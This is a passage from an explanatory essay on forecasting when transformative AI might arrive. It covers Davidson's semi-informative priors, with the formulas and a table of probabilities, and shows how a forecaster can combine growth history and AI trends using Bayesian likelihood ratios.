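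Some economists avoid this by refusing to forecast far ahead. Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. That is sound when measuring existing tools, but someone deciding on a thirty-year investment or a law still has to act on some view of the later decades. If they decline to state a probability, they usually end up acting as if the present will continue.

People's beliefs about AI can also affect the trend. Fisher and Severini warn that if companies and governments think artificial general intelligence is inevitable, they will race to build it first and so help bring it about. The compute trend depends on investors who expect large returns. If sceptics convinced enough of them otherwise, spending would fall and the trend would break, even if the technology could have kept improving.

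Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) accepts that AI may matter as much as electricity or the internet, but argues that its economic effects will take decades. It distinguishes progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which can go no faster than people and organisations change the way they work. On this view, compute and benchmark trends measure progress in methods but cannot date an economic transformation. AI that mattered only as much as electricity would also not count as transformative AI.

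The argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and factories, where mistakes have serious consequences and customers are cautious. It is weaker for AI companies that use AI in their own research, because they can adopt a new model as soon as they have trained it. Slow adoption elsewhere would then delay explosive growth, but AI systems could still become far more capable.

### A starting probability that uses neither record

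A forecaster who wants to combine the methods needs a starting estimate. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated how likely artificial general intelligence would seem to someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Davidson defines this as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Each year the isolated person hears how much time, labour and computing power has gone into the research, and that it has not yet succeeded, but hears nothing about benchmark scores or economic growth.

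The calculation treats each year as a trial that might succeed. The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures and no successes. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

Davidson rejects this result because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the very first year. It would have given 91% odds of success within ten years of 1956. It also gives different answers if one counts in months or in pairs of years. He therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, 1/*N*. After *n* failures, the chance on the next trial is

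1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

where *v* controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson usually sets *v* to 1. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is then

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

His central value for *N* is 300. With 64 failures by 2020 and 16 years left until 2036, the chance of success by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. The 64 failures lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, so the lack of success so far was weak evidence against success soon. If no such AI exists by the end of 2026, the same version gives 10/379, or 2.6%, for the ten years to 2036.

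The result depends mostly on *N*, which Davidson chose by comparing AI with other ambitious research. The 11 major scientific and technological advances he listed took a median of 75 years. He also considered how rarely a technology changes the nature of work. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks any *N* from 100 to 1,000 is reasonable.

A trial can also be a percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the compute used to develop the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so many trials would occur before 2036, which makes the probabilities higher. The table gives Davidson's 2021 estimates of the chance of success by 2036.

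| What counts as a trial | *N* = 1,000 | *N* = 300 | *N* = 100 | *N* = 100, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researchers' total work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

(*N* is the value for a calendar year. Davidson converted it for the other two rows.)

He averaged over such versions, with a 10% initial weight on the possibility that artificial general intelligence can't be built, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high estimates were 1% and 18% for 2036, and 5% and 35% for 2100. Karnofsky compared these starting probabilities with his own forecasts.

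One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation that Epoch AI published in 2022, thought the method useless. He objected that research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that also applies to all later trials. Davidson agrees that real research isn't a series of identical trials, but defends the method as a simple way to spread probability over the total effort that success might require. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of his.

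A more practical weakness is that the method ignores how close existing AI systems are to general intelligence. Davidson warned that this made his figures for the next few years too high, because the systems of 2021 were far from it. With the systems of 2026, the same omission might make near-term figures too low. He meant the result as a prior, a probability to revise in light of other evidence.

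### Combining the evidence

To revise a prior using Bayes' rule, a forecaster converts it into odds and multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event is going to happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event isn't.

As an illustration, suppose a sceptic gives transformative AI by some date a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99. She decides that the long acceleration of growth is 3 times as likely in a world where the event will happen, and that the AI trends are 10 times as likely. None of these numbers is an estimate from data. Her new odds are

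(1 × 3 × 10) / 99 = 30/99

which is a probability of 30/129, or about 23%.

The table repeats the calculation for people who reject one of the methods, with that method's ratio set to 1. The last column starts from 8%, the same as Davidson's figure for 2036.

| Evidence accepted | Starting from 1% | Starting from 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 8% |
| Growth record only | 2.9% | 21% |
| AI trends only | 9.2% | 47% |
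| Both | 23% | 72% |

A sceptic who rejects the growth record as evidence but cannot rebut the argument from AI trends should still raise her estimate about ninefold, if she accepts the ratio of 10. The starting estimate matters as much as the evidence, so two people who agree on both ratios can end up at 23% and 72%.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the second piece of evidence is as informative to someone who already knows the first as to someone who doesn't. If the AI trends multiply her odds by only 4 once she has taken the growth record into account, the odds are 12 to 99 and the probability is about 11%. If the growth record adds nothing to the AI trends, the probability is 9%.

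Growth history and AI trends share little data, but other kinds of evidence overlap a lot. Training compute, benchmark scores and time horizons all reflect the same few companies improving the same models, so a forecaster who gave each a ratio of 10 would be counting much of the evidence three times. Expert surveys overlap with all of them because the experts have seen these trends. Fisher and Severini also suspect that the surveys behind Bostrom's forecasts drew too heavily on people who already took the idea of a singularity seriously.

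Davidson's prior also overlaps with the evidence from both methods. He chose *N* partly by asking how often technology has transformed work, which uses some of the same history as the growth record. The versions that count growth in compute as trials already include part of the compute trend. The ratios applied to his 8% should therefore be smaller than those applied to a prior without that information, so the 72% in the table is probably too high even if 3 and 10 are the right ratios for such a prior.

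A ratio can also be less than one. The growth record includes steady growth in the richest countries since 1900, which is more likely if no explosion is coming. A forecaster who thinks this outweighs the earlier acceleration might give the whole record a ratio of one half. If she also gave the AI trends a ratio of 10 and started from a 1% prior, her final probability would be about 5%.

All of this assumes that both kinds of evidence bear on the same event. Often they don't, and then it is better to use the methods in sequence. A forecaster can use AI trends to estimate the chance that AI can do most human work by some date, then use growth theory to estimate the chance that such AI would cause explosive growth, as Davidson does in his estimate for 2100. If the chance of the capability by 2040 is 60%, and the chance that explosive growth would follow within ten years is 40%, the chance of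 both is 24%. Doubts about benchmarks then lower the 60%, doubts about bottlenecks and adoption lower the 40%, and doubts about population in 5000 BCE make little difference to either.
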